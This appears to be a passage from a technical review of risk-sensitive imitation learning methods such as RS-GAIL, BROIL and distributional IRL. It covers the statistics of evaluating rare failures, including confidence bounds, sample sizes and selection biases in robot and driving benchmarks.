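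RS-GAIL also needs practice in the environment. Lacotte and colleagues used 100 expert runs, compared with between 1 and 20 in the original GAIL experiments. Most of the data contributes little to estimating the tail, because only the worst runs carry information about it. Their version of CartPole, where the policy balances a pole on a cart, added random changes to the force. The mean reward over the worst 30% of runs was 208 for RS-GAIL, 163 for RAIL, 109 for GAIL and 294 for the expert. On the other three tasks, the 95% intervals for RS-GAIL and RAIL overlapped.

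### When the goal is uncertain

A policy can also do badly because it has misunderstood what the expert wanted. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, start from a probability distribution over possible reward functions. For each reward function $R$, they calculate the policy's expected return $\rho(\pi, R)$. Their method, BROIL, then maximises

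$$b\,\mathbb{E}_R[\rho(\pi,R)] + (1-b)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_R[\rho(\pi,R)],$$

where $b$ is between 0 and 1, and CVaR is now the mean return under the least favourable reward functions.

Suppose a shortcut is worth 10 under 90% of the possible rewards and −50 under the rest, while the long way is always worth 3. The shortcut has a mean value of 4, so a policy with $b = 1$ takes it. With CVaR over the worst 10%, the shortcut is worth $4b - 50(1-b)$, which is less than 3 when $b$ is below about 0.98.

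BROIL needs a distribution over rewards, features that describe those rewards, and a known model of how actions change the situation. It can then be written as a linear program, which a laptop can solve for thousands of situations in a few hundred seconds. One test involved deciding when to replace ageing machine parts in a factory. A policy optimized only for the average never replaced them, while the most cautious policy always replaced them in the oldest machines.

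In a small gridworld, the only demonstration avoided red cells but didn't show how bad they were. A version of BROIL that measures return relative to the demonstrator had a higher expected return and a better CVaR than two earlier methods. Brown and colleagues evaluated the policies with the same distribution of rewards that BROIL optimises, so the test doesn't show what happens if that distribution is wrong. BROIL also averages return over runs before it takes the CVaR, so a crash in one run in 1,000 barely changes $\rho(\pi,R)$. It therefore protects against a wrong reward function much more than against a rare accident.

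### Recent successors

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, argue that matching the mean and one CVaR captures too little of an expert's attitude to risk, so they match the whole distribution of returns. They also object that RAIL and RS-GAIL learn policies that choose actions based only on the current situation. Such policies can't copy an expert who takes fewer risks after a bad start.

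Their simplest method, RS-BC, is behaviour cloning with the reward collected so far as an extra input. It needs no simulator, but it does need the expert's reward function. After 10,000 demonstrations in random problems with two situations, two actions and five steps, the distance from the expert's return distribution was 0.005 for RS-BC and 0.068 for plain cloning. With 300 situations and five actions, the distances were 0.166 and 0.174, so the extra input hardly helped. A distance of $\epsilon$ guarantees a CVaR within $\epsilon/\alpha$ of the expert's, which is again a loose bound for the rarest outcomes.

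In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025) treat the reward as random, so the same action may receive a different reward each time. They learn the reward's distribution from fixed demonstrations, without further practice. They look for rewards under which the expert's return is at least as high as the policy's at every quantile. The policy then maximises a measure of risk, usually CVaR. They report state-of-the-art results on simulated robots, but they describe the risk measure mainly as a way to learn the reward distribution, not as protection against rare failures.

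### How many runs does a claim about rare failures need?

Many robot studies give each policy ten attempts per task, as Hejna and colleagues did for Re-Mix. If a policy succeeds in eight of ten, the exact 95% interval for its true success rate runs from 44% to 97%. With 80 successes in 100 attempts, the interval narrows to between 71% and 87%. A study needs about 200 attempts per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the success rate from 80% to 90%.

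A test with no failures also leaves room for a substantial failure rate. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{-\log 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. These limits are approximately three divided by the number of runs. The approximation is rough for ten runs, where it gives 30% and the exact limit is 26%.

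These runs must all contain the rare case. If it makes up 0.03% of driving, collecting 300 examples by random sampling takes about a million segments. Comparing two policies takes even more runs, roughly 4,700 per policy for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. Bronstein and colleagues' main driving test, with 20,000 segments, was large enough to detect such a drop.

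The calculations assume that the runs are independent, and they describe one trained policy. A claim about a training method also requires training several policies, because two policies trained the same way can fail in different places.

### The lowest of several noisy scores

Suppose a policy's true success rate is 80% on each of six tasks, and researchers test it ten times on each. The lowest of the six scores will average about 63%, because it comes from the task where the policy was unluckiest. With 100 attempts per task, the lowest score will average about 75%.

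If the researchers then retest only that unlucky task with a new policy that is no better, the task's score will rise from 63% to 80% on average. They could easily mistake this for a gain on the hardest task.

The same effect can hide a real gain. If another policy succeeds 60% of the time on one task and 95% on the other five, its true minimum is 60%, compared with 80% for the even policy. But with ten attempts per task, the reported minimums will average about 60% and 63%, so the even policy's 20-point advantage shrinks to about 3 points. Its disadvantage in average success rate, 80% against 89%, does not shrink. Small tests are therefore biased against methods that succeed in making performance more even.

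The mean of the worst fraction of runs has the opposite bias. It tends to understate how bad the worst outcomes are, as does CVaR computed from a small batch.

Choosing the best of many policies creates another bias. Lacotte and colleagues evaluated the last 100 policies from each training run and also averaged only the top ten, chosen separately for each measure. They say that RS-GAIL's advantage becomes statistically significant when only the top ten are counted. But some policies will be in the top ten through luck. The reported mean and CVaR can also come from different policies, and a user can't deploy one policy for its mean and another for its CVaR. Testing the selected policies again on new runs would remove the effect of luck.

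### What would a convincing test include?

Researchers should choose the hard cases before training and keep them, and near-copies of them, out of the training data. They shouldn't choose the cases based on where one policy did badly, as Test14-Hard does, partly because some of those failures will have been bad luck. They should also specify the failure they want to reduce and decide how many runs to make.

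Each policy then has to run in closed loop. Running both policies on the same cases makes the comparison more precise, because only the cases where their results differ can show which is better. When only the baseline fails in nine cases and only the new policy fails in one, a split at least that uneven would have about a 2% probability if the two policies performed equally well.

The test should also include ordinary cases. Suppose a hard case makes up 0.03% of driving segments, and reweighting cuts its failure rate from 20% to 10%. That prevents three failures per 100,000 segments. If the failure rate in ordinary driving rises from 0.100% to 0.104%, that rise adds about four. Reliably detecting such a small rise would take about 10 million ordinary segments per policy, so most studies can only put an upper limit on the harm. They should report that limit next to the gain on hard cases,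 along with how severe each kind of failure is.
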